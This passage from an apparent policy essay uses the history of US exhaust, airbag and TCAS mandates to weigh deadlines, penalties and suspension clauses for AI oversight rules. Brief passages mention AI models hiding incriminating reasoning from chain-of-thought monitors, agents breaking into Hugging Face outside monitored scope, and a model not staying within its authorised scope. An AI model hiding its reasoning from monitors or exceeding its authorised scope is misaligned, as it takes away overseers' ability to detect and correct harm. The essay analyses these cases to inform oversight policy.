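The American companies went to court, and on 10 February 1973 the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears challenges to the EPA's decisions under the act, sent the case back to the agency. But it accepted one of the EPA's main arguments, rejecting the carmakers' claim that "available" technology meant technology that existed when they applied. Carmakers needed about two years to prepare their factories for a new model, and their own engineers admitted that they could keep improving the design during that time, so the court ruled that the EPA could count progress it had good reason to expect.

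The court split the burden of proof between the carmakers and the EPA. The companies held the test data, so they had to show that the technology was unavailable, by the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not. They had done so with results from real cars. The EPA had only its prediction against those results, so it had to show that its method of predicting was reliable. The court found that it had not, because the agency had left several assumptions unexplained, departed from the academy's method and given no margin of error. The EPA had based its forecast that the three big carmakers could comply on one Ford, one Chrysler and one hypothetical GM car.

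The judges also weighed the risk of wrongly suspending the limits against the risk of wrongly refusing to. George Allen, an enforcement official at the EPA, had argued that the agency should refuse a suspension when in doubt. He said it could relax the limits later if it wrongly refused, but if it wrongly suspended them, companies would rely on the decision and nobody could reverse it.

The court came to the opposite conclusion, partly because relaxing the standard late would put the company that had prepared properly at a disadvantage. Cleaner cars at that time drove worse. If the EPA held firm until 1974 and then gave way because one company could not comply, the prepared company, which looked likely to be Ford, would be left with a worse-performing car. The court also expected that the government would not enforce a refusal by shutting the industry down. About one American job in seven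 depended on car production, and the court wrote that this power "would undoubtedly never be exercised".

Wrongly granting a suspension, by contrast, would do modest harm. Cars of model year 1974 already had to emit 80% less hydrocarbon and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled cars, so another year at that level would add little pollution. Drivers might even keep old, dirty cars longer if the 1975 models were expensive or unpleasant to drive. The court saw the one-year suspension as a "safety valve" that made it easier to hold firm on the final deadline, and warned that its ruling gave no support to further delay.

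Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He doubted that judges could assess deterioration factors at all, and would have required the EPA to open its method to challenge before it decided. The disagreement matters wherever regulators must forecast a technology, because it concerns whether judges should check the forecast itself or how the agency made it.

### California first

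Ruckelshaus had 60 days to decide again, and he now had new evidence. Six cars from GM's latest test fleet had completed 50,000 miles. Three met the 1975 limits at the end and two more came close. His ruling of 11 April, reprinted in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973), answered the court's criticisms with a more cautious forecast, which he put at 95% confidence. By that estimate GM could certify at least 93% of its sales, Ford 55%, American Motors and International Harvester 26%, and Chrysler none. In February the court had worried about penalising Ford for its lead, but by April GM was well ahead.

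Across the industry the figure came to 66%, too little to meet demand for new cars. But Ruckelshaus gave most weight to the problem of production. Companies would have to fit more than ten million catalysts in a single year with almost no experience of making or handling them, and they had already cut short their usual testing of new assembly lines. The carmakers had an obvious interest in giving this warning, but Ruckelshaus took it seriously because two manufacturers of catalysts or their components, which stood to gain from a national requirement, gave it too.

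He therefore suspended the 1975 limits. For most states he set interim limits of 1.5 grams per mile of hydrocarbons and 15 of carbon monoxide, about half the 1974 levels, which he thought most models could meet without a catalyst. For California he set limits of 0.9 and 9.0, low enough that for one year the performance standard in effect required a particular technology, the catalyst, on every new passenger car sold there. California had asked for a weaker carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams, but he refused because he wanted to make sure that carmakers used catalysts.

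California accounted for about a tenth of national sales, had its own regulators, and already had a special right under federal law to set stricter limits. The separate California limit also spread experience with catalysts across the industry, because every company had to fit them to part of each model line. Under a single national limit set between the two, the companies furthest behind might have needed catalysts on nearly all their cars while the leaders needed few, so the weakest firms would have carried most of the risk.

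The good-faith requirement proved hard to enforce. Per dollar of sales, Chrysler had spent about a third as much on emission control as Ford and GM. It had also chosen a catalyst supplier with little experience of the type it needed, largely to save about $5 a car. Ruckelshaus found that Chrysler had sacrificed some progress to save money, and he had "serious reservations", but he ruled that it had met the condition. A finding of bad faith could have closed the company in 1975 and put its workers out of a job, which was too severe a penalty for him to use even on the firm that most deserved it.

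### How the converter works, and the petrol it needed

A converter of the kind carmakers were testing is a metal can in the exhaust pipe. Inside is either a ceramic honeycomb or a bed of pellets, coated with a thin layer of a metal such as platinum. Exhaust gas passes over the metal, which speeds up reactions with oxygen without being used up. Carbon monoxide becomes carbon dioxide,

$$2\,\mathrm{CO} + \mathrm{O_2} \rightarrow 2\,\mathrm{CO_2}$$

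and hydrocarbons become carbon dioxide and water. Because these reactions add oxygen, engineers call the device an oxidation catalyst. An air pump supplies the extra oxygen. Ruckelshaus estimated that even a mediocre catalyst would destroy 80% of the carbon monoxide and about half of the hydrocarbons that reached it.

Lead stops catalytic converters from working. Refiners added it to petrol to raise the octane rating, and it coats the catalyst metal and keeps the exhaust gas from touching it. The limits on cars therefore also required a rule for oil companies. The EPA ordered them to sell petrol with no more than 0.05 grams of lead per gallon, which had to be generally available by July 1974. A separate rule, which the agency justified on health grounds, reduced the average lead content of each refinery's petrol in stages, from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.6 in 1978.

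A car with a poisoned catalyst runs as it did before, so the driver doesn't notice that its exhaust is dirtier. Chain-of-thought monitoring can fail in much the same way, because a model that leaves the incriminating part out of its written reasoning goes on working normally while the monitor reports nothing. The nearest equivalent to the unleaded petrol rule would be a requirement that developers keep reasoning readable, alongside any requirement to read it.

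Nitrogen oxides needed different chemistry. To make them harmless, a catalyst has to remove oxygen, for example by passing it to carbon monoxide:

$$2\,\mathrm{NO} + 2\,\mathrm{CO} \rightarrow \mathrm{N_2} + 2\,\mathrm{CO_2}$$

An oxidation catalyst needs spare oxygen, which interferes with the reaction that breaks down nitrogen oxides. Carmakers could instead feed some exhaust back into the engine, which lowered the combustion temperature so that less nitrogen oxide formed, but this reduced engine power. In July 1973 the EPA also suspended the nitrogen oxide limit. Jongmin Lee reports that the carmakers, the National Academy of Sciences and the EPA all agreed there had been little progress.

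The three-way catalyst treats carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides at once. It works only if the engine burns close to 14.6 parts of air to one part of fuel by weight, because the exhaust then contains just enough oxygen to convert the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. Ford engineers had developed a way to hold that ratio, but the company had not patented it. In production cars, a sensor measures the oxygen in the exhaust and a control unit continuously adjusts the fuel. Three-way systems became standard on American cars around 1981. Congress had set the nitrogen oxide deadline in 1970, before anyone had a practical way to meet the limit, and that deadline slipped further than any other part of the law.

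A cleaner engine might have made the converter unnecessary. According to Ruckelshaus, Honda had designed one that met the 1975 limits "with ease" by changing how the fuel burned. He expected other companies to need considerably more than five years to convert their factories to it. But they could add the converter to the engines they already made, so a short deadline favoured it, whichever technology was better in the long run.

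### The limits of 1977

The EPA and Congress delayed the deadline three times in all, including the one-year suspension, moving it to model year 1978, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977* (1977). In 1975 President Gerald Ford asked Congress to change the limits as part of an energy bill, according to a draft statement attached to Loen and Leppert's *Auto Emission Standards* (1975), a White House memo.

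By the summer of 1977 the carmakers had still not met the limits, and production of 1978 models was about to start, so their new cars would soon be illegal to sell. A bill that would have given them another extension had failed the year before, after a filibuster that the industry supported. Management and the car workers' union now lobbied together for a delay and a permanent relaxation, while environmental groups backed a stricter bill from Senator Edmund Muskie, who had sponsored the 1970 law. A committee of both houses settled the numbers after a three-week deadlock, and President Jimmy Carter signed the result on 7 August.

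| Limits in grams per mile | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit, 1975, most states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim limit, 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Goal of the 1970 law | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 1977 law, model years 1978 and 1979 | 1.5 | 15 | 2.0 |
| 1977 law, model year 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
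| 1977 law, model year 1981 onwards | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

The hydrocarbon limit took effect five years late and the carbon monoxide limit six. The new nitrogen oxides limit was also five years late and was two and a half times as high as the original. The original figure of 0.4 remained only as a non-binding research objective. Events closely followed the court's forecast. Muskie had said in 1970 that he expected Congress to act if a shutdown were in sight, and it did. Because the EPA had such narrow power to suspend the limits, the pressure for delay moved to Congress.

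Even so, the 1981 limits required new cars to emit 95% less hydrocarbon, 96% less carbon monoxide and 71% less nitrogen oxide than a car without controls. These limits applied to new models under test, and cars in use can emit more, as Ruckelshaus acknowledged in 1973.

The academy estimated in 1973 that emission controls would make a 1975 car with a catalyst cost about $160 more than a 1973 car, with the catalyst itself accounting for $57. Chrysler said unleaded petrol would cost 4 cents a gallon more, but Ruckelshaus preferred a study's estimate that the extra production cost would be less than a quarter of a cent. The academy had warned in an earlier report that the controls, mainly those for nitrogen oxides, could raise fuel use by up to 12%. By 1973 most witnesses, including GM and American Motors, expected catalysts to cause little or no loss of fuel economy.

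### Predictions and outcome

The industry had forecast much worse. *Clean Air Act of 1970*, a page on the Cry Wolf Project's campaign site, which collects business warnings about regulation, quotes the carmakers' association telling senators that manufacturers "would be forced to shut down". Lee Iacocca, then an executive at Ford, said the bill could prevent continued car production and threatened the whole American economy. Earnest Starkman, a vice-president of GM, said GM's entire production could conceivably stop if it had to fit converters to all its 1975 models.

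The shutdown that carmakers had forecast did not happen. The EPA did not require converters on every 1975 car, but GM fitted them to nearly all its American models that year anyway, and its production did not stop. The carmakers' forecast that they could not meet the full limits in 1975 held up better, since they did not meet them until 1981. It is harder to tell how far they were unable to meet the limits and how far they chose not to. Chrysler, which had spent far less than Ford and GM, was also the most opposed to using catalysts. Starkman told the EPA in 1973 that GM was "on a very steep learning curve", which suggests that the technology could be made to work.

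The law brought the catalytic converter into use within about four years and achieved the full emission cuts it required for two pollutants in about ten. This supports a narrower claim than either side made.

### What a suspension clause for AI oversight would weigh

Congress nominally gave carmakers five model years, but they had only from the end of 1970 until the late summer of 1974, when the 1975 models went on sale. Preparing the factories took about two years of that. The engines whose exhaust the catalytic converter had to clean changed slowly during this period, whereas AI developers replace their leading models within months. A five-year deadline for an oversight method would cover many generations of models, and a method that was ready for one could fail on the next, as the decline in monitorability between OpenAI's Sol and Astra suggests.

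Software needs no retooled factory, so the lead time could be much shorter. OpenAI had extended its monitoring by September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face that July. Finding out whether a method works on a more capable model takes longer, and nobody can schedule that reliably. A deadline tied to the release of each new model would probably fit better than one set by calendar year.

Carmakers won their suspension in part because tests showed that the technology was not ready. If a regulator copied that rule for AI, a developer could present evidence that its monitors miss sabotage and be excused from monitoring well. For cars this was tolerable, since a suspension meant another year of roughly the same exhaust. With AI, such evidence might be a reason to hold back the model. A suspension clause would need to specify whether to waive the requirement or delay the release.

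Wrongly refusing to suspend the 1975 standards would have stopped the sale of new cars, with no lawful product to replace them. An AI developer that cannot release a new model can usually keep selling the old one, and OpenAI stayed in business when it delayed parts of Astra's development and release in 2026. Refusing a suspension would therefore do less damage in AI, and the threat to refuse would be more believable, at least if the rule covers only new models and rivals face the same rule. The harm from wrongly granting a suspension is harder to judge. The academy could estimate the extra pollution from one more year of 1974 cars, but no one can yet make a comparable estimate for a year of poorly supervised AI, which might include several releases.

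The court's division of the burden of proof would be easier to apply to AI oversight. Developers hold the data on how their monitors perform, so they should have to produce it, and a regulator that overrides their test results with a forecast should have to defend the forecast. Both requirements depend on a test that the two sides accept and on a body like the academy, with access to the models and no stake in the answer.

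Interim requirements would be harder to design for AI than for cars. The California rule worked because a car sold in Oregon without a catalyst did no special damage. OpenAI also monitored only part of its work at first, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were outside that part. A phase-in for AI would have to start with the uses where a failure could do the most harm, and false alarms are also likely to be most disruptive there.

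Any clause would also need a penalty smaller than closure, so that a regulator could act on a finding of bad faith. For factories and power stations, the 1977 law set a fine equal to what the owner gained by complying late, including the equipment and running costs it had avoided, minus whatever it had spent towards compliance in the meantime. For AI, a regulator could start with the value of the computing that a developer saved by not monitoring, using a figure such as OpenAI's 20%. Such a fine would also protect developers who had already paid for monitoring if the regulator later gave their rivals more time.

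## Why the airbag rule stalled while the exhaust rule held

The airbag rule applied to the same carmakers as the exhaust limits and carried a similar threat, since the 1966 safety law also banned the sale of any car that failed a standard. Carmakers met the full limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide five and six years late, respectively, but passive protection, first due in 1973, did not reach every new car until model year 1990. The government had issued about 60 rulemaking notices on passive protection by 1983, according to the Supreme Court's opinion on one of the rule's many reversals, *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm Mut. Auto* (White, 1983).

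### A date that kept moving

The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, had required seat belts in new cars since 1967, but only 25% to 30% of motorists wore them around 1970, according to Lee and colleagues. In 1969 the department proposed requiring devices that would protect people without any action on their part. Engineers offered the airbag, which inflates when a sensor detects a crash, and the automatic belt, which stays fastened to the door and closes around the occupant. All the officials named in the table below were Secretaries of Transportation.

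| Year | Who changed the rule | New date for passive protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | John Volpe | July 1973 for front seats, July 1974 for all seats |
| 1971 | Volpe, after President Nixon intervened | August 1975 |
| 1975 | The department | August 1976 |
| 1976 | William Coleman | None (suspended indefinitely) |
| 1977 | Brock Adams | Model year 1982 for large cars, 1984 for all |
| 1981 | Andrew Lewis | A one-year delay, then cancellation |
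| 1984 | Elizabeth Dole | 10% of cars in model year 1987, rising to all in 1990 |
| 1991 | Congress | Airbags in all cars by model year 1998 |

The delay of 1971 began in the White House. On 27 April Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford complained to Nixon about pollution controls and the cost of airbags. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) uses White House papers and sworn testimony to reconstruct what happened next. Nixon had his aides tell Volpe to stop the rule. Volpe objected strenuously, but Nixon refused to change his mind. One of the aides then agreed on a new date with the carmakers, who told him it was entirely acceptable but that they would say publicly they had wanted a later one. Albaum is not neutral, since he worked for an insurer that supported airbags and sat on the board of an institute that campaigned for them, but his account of this agreement quotes the aide's memo to the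 president.

Until the new date, carmakers could fit ordinary belts with an ignition interlock, which kept the engine from starting until people had buckled up. NHTSA cited no research on whether interlocks raised belt use, and Albaum says there was none. Most carmakers chose the interlock for their 1974 models. Drivers hated it and often disconnected the wires, according to *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004). In 1974, Congress banned interlock rules and gave itself a veto over any future standard that carmakers could meet with something other than seat belts.

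Coleman suspended the requirement in December 1976, in the last weeks of Gerald Ford's presidency. He had found passive devices technologically and economically feasible, but he expected the public to resist them and proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars first. Adams dropped the trial within months of taking over and set new dates for the requirement. The D.C. Circuit upheld his rule in 1979, rejecting one group's claim that the evidence was too thin and another group's claim that the phase-in was too slow.

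After Ronald Reagan took office, Transportation Secretary Drew Lewis reopened the rule because of the car industry's financial troubles, and NHTSA cancelled it in October 1981. In 1977 the agency had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, mostly of a kind that owners could detach and leave off for good. NHTSA concluded that the rule might add very little safety for about $1 billion. Its decision had little to do with whether the devices worked. The carmakers had chosen the weakest device the performance standard allowed, and the agency treated that choice as grounds for dropping the standard.

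State Farm, a car insurer, sued over the cancellation, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court held that it was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA, which still called airbag technology sound, should at least have considered requiring airbags alone. Five of them also faulted the way it had dismissed automatic belts. The ruling required the agency to reconsider and give reasons, but did not reinstate the rule. By then carmakers had also lost the preparation they had made over several years for model year 1982. In October 1982 NHTSA reported, based on what they had told it, that they could not comply before September 1985.

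Dole's 1984 rule let carmakers choose between automatic belts, airbags and any other passive device that passed the test. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae*, filed in a later lawsuit over cars without airbags, explains that she had rejected an airbags-only rule. She thought the public would more easily accept a mix of devices, and that some owners would not pay to replace an airbag after a crash. She still encouraged airbags by letting a carmaker count each car that protected the driver with something other than an automatic belt as one and a half cars towards its quota.

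Dole's rule also provided that the requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed laws by April 1989 making people wear seat belts. Carmakers funded a national campaign for such laws. Airbag supporters lobbied for them too, but tried to have them written to fall short of the rule's minimum conditions so that they would not count. California's law would have repealed itself if the department had counted it. By 1986 the states with belt laws held about half the population, and the laws apparently did not meet the conditions. The requirement did not lapse, and many more Americans now had to wear seat belts.

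### Why the two rules diverged

*Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) attributes the difference to politics and procedure, not to the complexity or cost of the devices. The table of dates supports this explanation. Each Secretary of Transportation could reverse the previous one's decisions by issuing a notice. The EPA could give carmakers only one extra year on each exhaust limit, and only Congress could grant more. In the meeting where he complained to Nixon about airbags, Henry Ford also complained at length about pollution controls. The airbag date moved within six months, but the exhaust dates did not change until 1973, after the companies had won in court.

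A deadline in a statute did not guarantee that a rule would hold, since Congress banned the interlock in 1974 and relaxed the exhaust limits in 1977. But the carmakers had to win the 1977 change in public, when a shutdown was close, and the new law still set a firm date and kept the original limits for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide.

Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave assume the airbag was ready when the rule demanded it. The objection has some merit. A driver can feel worn brakes, but an airbag may sit unused for years and must then inflate within milliseconds, and it must never go off by accident. In October 1971 NHTSA admitted that it had not finished specifying the crash dummies for its test. The following year a federal court upheld the rule in principle but sent the dummy specifications back to the agency. Some faults took decades to emerge. NHTSA formally acknowledged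 only in 1996 that airbags could kill children in the front seat (National Academies, *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making*, 2026).

Readiness explains little of the delay after the mid-1970s, though. Coleman suspended the rule while calling the devices feasible, and NHTSA cancelled it in 1981 while vouching for the technology. The weak deadline also held airbags back. GM ordered 100,000 sets of sensors and tooled up to build more than 100,000 cars with airbags, then abandoned the programme. Abeles thinks the government's failure to hold to a rule contributed significantly to that decision. He also blames GM for giving up quickly and never putting its full marketing effort behind the bags.

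That programme is the main evidence for the third account, which the policy scholar John Graham set out in his 1989 book *Auto Safety*. He argued that airbags came back in the late 1980s largely because buyers had begun to want them. Demand had been weak in the 1970s. GM had hoped to sell 300,000 airbag cars or more but sold a little over 10,000 between 1974 and 1976, even though choosing the airbag let buyers avoid the hated interlock. The option cost $225 to $315. John DeLorean, a former GM executive, claimed that GM's usual costing method would have put it at about $100, so the high price may have deterred some buyers.

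Fifteen years later the market had changed. Chrysler made airbags standard on all its domestic cars in 1988. Abeles reports that Detroit's three carmakers sold a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 and nearly two million in 1990. In surveys, the share of buyers who ranked safety as the feature they valued most rose from less than a tenth in the 1980s to roughly a third in the 1990s.

Those buyers were choosing under a rule, however, that required some passive device in every new car by model year 1990. For most carmakers the alternative to an airbag was an automatic belt, which customers found awkward and intrusive. Chrysler's director of federal affairs tied the company's choice to the mandate, saying that selling airbags as an option lost its point "when you must have passive restraints in all vehicles". Carmakers seem to have installed a passive device because of the rule and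 chosen the airbag because buyers preferred it.

Weak demand doesn't explain why the airbag rule fared worse than the exhaust rule either. An airbag protects the person who pays for it, whereas cleaner exhaust mostly benefits other people, so demand alone should have made the catalytic converter harder to introduce. But customers could provoke politicians. The interlock annoyed millions of drivers every morning, and Coleman cited likely public resistance when he suspended the airbag rule. AI monitoring can annoy people in the same way. OpenAI warns that the customer version of its monitor will sometimes stop legitimate work. A rule that made every developer install something similar could be scrapped, as the interlock was, if the false-alarm rate were high.

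Carmakers were already rushing to install airbags when Congress finally required them by name in 1991. The law made airbags compulsory in all cars by model year 1998 and in light trucks a year later, but it mostly spread a device that buyers had already accepted.

NHTSA had largely given up forcing technology by then. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) describes how the agency lost badly when courts reviewed its rules but did well when it recalled defective cars, and so turned to recalls. When it returned to writing rules in earnest, around 2000, it mostly required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, so the industry had little reason to sue. An agency in charge of a best-available requirement for AI could similarly end up interpreting "best available" as whatever the leading developers had already decided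 to do.

### What a firm weighs

A firm deciding whether to obey a rule can compare what compliance costs with what it expects to lose by refusing. If $C$ is the cost of compliance, $F$ the penalty and $p$ the chance that the regulator enforces it, the firm invests when

$$C < p \times F$$

The exhaust rule looks very strong on this test. The fine could reach $10,000 a car, while the academy estimated that complying would add about $160 to a car's price. If that increase roughly matched the cost of complying, a carmaker had reason to comply if it saw more than a 1.6% chance of paying the fine.

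The airbag rule was weak because $p$, the chance that a carmaker would be penalized for breaking it, was low. That chance is the product of three others: that the rule is in force on the day it is due to take effect, that the regulator discovers the breach, and that it then imposes the penalty. Carmakers had watched the date slip in 1971, 1975 and 1976, so they had good reason to doubt that the next one would hold. They could also lower $p$ themselves by persuading one cabinet secretary to grant a delay. This cost far less than re-equipping factories, so lobbying was the better investment as long as it worked. GM, which prepared early, lost money on every airbag it sold.

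For AI, the clearest penalty on the books is European. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Imagine a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. The largest fine it can face is

$$F = 0.03 \times \$50\text{ billion} = \$1.5\text{ billion}$$

If a developer spends $3 billion a year on computing for work that it ought to monitor, and monitoring adds 20%, as OpenAI estimates for its own system, compliance costs $600 million a year. The developer has a reason to pay that only if it thinks the chance of the full fine is above 40%.

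If obeying the rule costs a developer $600 million and the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, the developer breaks even when the chance of receiving that fine is 40%. That chance is hard to reach. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the rule is still in force when its compliance date arrives, a 50% chance that the Commission discovers the breach, and a 50% chance that it then imposes the maximum fine. Together these give a 20% chance, so the expected fine is $300 million, half the cost of obeying. If the Commission were certain to discover the breach, perhaps because it had inspectors inside the company, the chance would double to 40%.

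The ceiling also limits the fine's effect. If the same developer spent more than $7.5 billion on computing for that work, monitoring would cost more than $1.5 billion, and paying the maximum fine every year would be cheaper. The 1977 law instead fined late factories and power stations the amount they saved, and a fine set that way would rise with the saving. But it would remove the advantage of breaking the rule only if the regulator caught every offender. With a 20% chance of enforcement, the fine would have to be five times the saving. For a saving of $600 million, that is $3 billion, or 6% of the developer's turnover.

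These sums leave out some of a developer's incentives to comply. After an accident, it may face lawsuits or lose customers, and it suffers some of the damage itself. Good monitoring may also be worth having for its own sake. The formula is most useful for comparing rules. For example, a higher ceiling does little if nobody expects the regulator to reach it.

The car laws had the opposite problem, because their penalties were too severe to use. GM sold about 3.5 million cars in the United States in 1982. At $10,000 per car, the fine for a year's sales on that scale would have been $35 billion, and it is hard to imagine any government collecting it. Barring a carmaker's whole model year from sale was just as implausible, as the D.C. Circuit had said in 1973. Ruckelshaus was unwilling to close even Chrysler, the company that had tried least. The threat weakens further when every firm is late,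 because the regulator can punish one company while its rivals supply the market, but it can't easily shut down all of them. Each firm therefore has some reason to hope that the others will fall behind too.

Dole's phase-in was easier to enforce. If a company had to protect 10% of its cars and managed only 8%, the shortfall was small and measurable, and the government could respond without shutting anything down. An AI regulator could similarly require developers to monitor a rising share of their agents' work, starting with the riskiest, and give 1.5 times the credit for work monitored with a stronger method.

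### Who could enforce a deadline for AI oversight

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and impose the fines. It can also restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, which is the nearest equivalent to barring a model year. If a fifth of the imagined developer's turnover came from Europe, a year's ban on all its models would cost it $10 billion in sales. On the figures above, a 6% chance of such a ban would be enough to make monitoring worthwhile. A ban on one new model would cost much less, because the old ones would stay on sale, but the Commission might actually impose it.

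The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it gives the Commission no oversight method or adoption deadline to enforce. A deadline would have to come from new legislation or from a demanding interpretation of the existing duty, such as METR's reading of the Code of Practice as a commitment to exceed best practice.

Unlike NHTSA, the Commission cannot change the act's dates alone, because they are set in legislation, but the European Parliament and the member states can. In July 2026, days before the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI were due to apply, an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Carmakers got their 1977 reprieve at a similar point, when production of the new models was about to start. The postponement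 did not cover the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but developers would have to consider it when estimating whether a future oversight deadline would hold.

In the United States, the federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord under which the companies accept internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The auditor might raise the chance that somebody discovers a lapse, but the accord has no legal force, so the expected penalty (the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty) is still zero, apart from any embarrassment. The accord also depends on the president's goodwill, as the airbag date did in 1971. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported.

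Federal agencies can still act against individual companies under general law. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an investigation may lead to penalties for past conduct, but it does not set requirements that developers must meet by a given date.

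The remaining option is to rely on developers' own promises. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is a purer form of the weakness that Gerard and Lave found in NHTSA, because the company that has to keep the promise can also amend it. Anthropic made the change because it did not want to be the only developer to stop, as the case for regulation predicts.

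OpenAI did stop some of its work in 2026. It halted training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. These decisions were costly, and they show that developers sometimes hold back. But OpenAI made them after something had gone wrong or a test had failed, so they are weak evidence that a developer would install an unfinished oversight method by a set date, at an expense its rivals did not bear, without an accident to prompt it.

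A legislature that wanted a believable deadline could write the date and the fine into the statute, as Congress did for exhaust, and let an agency choose the method and revise it as models change. It could also copy the protection that rescued the airbag rule by requiring the agency to justify any postponement on the record and letting outsiders challenge it in court. In 1981, State Farm had the money to sue and a reason to do so, because fewer injuries meant lower payouts for car insurers. It is less clear who would be in that position if a government postponed a rule on AI oversight.

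## Collision avoidance in airliners: requiring a device still under development

Congress set a schedule for airlines to install the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) while engineers were still changing its software. Airlines, like carmakers, got more time to comply, but the December 1989 law that allowed the extension also required a year of data collection from aircraft already flying with the device.

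### How TCAS II works

Airliners carry a transponder, a radio that answers radar signals so that controllers on the ground can identify the aircraft. TCAS II sends similar signals from the aircraft itself, about once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft answer. A booklet from the FAA (the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American air safety) explains what follows. From successive replies, a computer tracks how far away each aircraft is, and at what altitude if the transponder reports it. It then estimates the time left before the two aircraft are closest:

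$$\tau = \frac{\text{distance}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

Two airliners ten nautical miles apart and approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots have 40 seconds before they meet.

At roughly that point the system warns the pilots to look for the other aircraft. With 20 to 30 seconds left, depending on altitude, it orders them to climb, descend or hold a safe vertical speed. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two units coordinate over a data link so that their orders don't conflict.

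TCAS II cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder. If the other aircraft's transponder doesn't report altitude, it can warn the pilots but can't tell them whether to climb or descend.

### From the Grand Canyon to Cerritos

Work on collision avoidance began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. By the early 1970s several manufacturers had systems that worked in staged encounters. The FAA and the airlines rejected them because they would have set off so many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace that pilots would have stopped trusting them. Each system also protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. In the mid-1970s engineers solved that problem by using the transponders that airliners already carried.

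In 1981 the FAA chose an improved version of this design. The agency's head, Lynn Helms, said, "First we're going to crawl with TCAS, then walk, then jog, then run." Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype that winter with the displays hidden from the pilots. Its pilots did not fly with a visible display until 1987.

On 31 August 1986 an Aeromexico airliner and a small private Piper collided over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing 82 people, 15 of them on the ground. The Piper had entered controlled airspace without clearance, and its transponder did not report altitude. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, had been asking for an airborne collision avoidance system since 1969. In its *Safety Recommendation* (1987), the board said it believed that TCAS on the airliner and an altitude-reporting transponder on the Piper would together have prevented the collision.

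Until then, the FAA had left it to industry to bring the system into use. Three weeks after Cerritos, FAA head Donald Engen announced a mandate. "We're going to force the issue," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA to Order Collision Alerts Put on Airliners*. The agency had spent more than $50 million on development, but an official complained that no private company was moving to build and sell a product. The airlines wanted the faults removed first, and their spokesman warned that a false reading might cause an accident.

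### Eighteen months, then thirty

Congress required TCAS II in an act signed on 30 December 1987. The act gave the FAA 18 months to finish developing and certifying the system, and airlines then had 30 months from certification to install it on every airliner with more than 30 seats. The act also ordered the FAA to require altitude-reporting transponders in busy airspace, because TCAS could not give pilots instructions for avoiding an aircraft that lacked one. Catalytic converters had similarly depended on unleaded petrol.

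As written, the act allowed late certification to delay the installation deadline. But the FAA treated the certification and installation periods as a single limit of 48 months, and its final rule, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), set the deadline at 30 December 1991. The agency had told Congress that complete certification within 18 months would be extremely difficult because there were several equipment designs and many types of aircraft.

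The word "certification" was also ambiguous. *TCAS Development and the Federal Role* (1989), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, explains that the FAA could approve a performance standard before anyone had tested it in flight, but that every aircraft model needed separate approval for its TCAS installation. A law requiring "validated" AI monitors would likewise have to say whether one validation is enough or whether developers must repeat it for each new model and each use.

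Half of the 70 responses to the FAA's proposal raised concerns about the schedule, and many asked the agency to wait for the results of airline trials. In the first trial, on two United Airlines aircraft, TCAS gave 933 warnings and 68 orders in 2,066 flight hours, or about one warning every two hours and one order every 30. The FAA replied that any fundamental problem would already have appeared and that the law did not allow later dates.

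The FAA also could not show that the rule was worth its cost. It expected the rule to cost the larger airlines $563 million over 15 years. It estimated the benefits at $207 million to $724 million, because the number of collisions expected in that time ranged from two to seven. Congress had already decided that the rule was in the public interest.

The same rule required airliners with 10 to 30 seats to carry TCAS I, a simpler version that only gives warnings. No manufacturer had built one. The FAA allowed six years, and regional airlines later told the FAA that development was more than 18 months behind.

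### Equipping part of the fleet first

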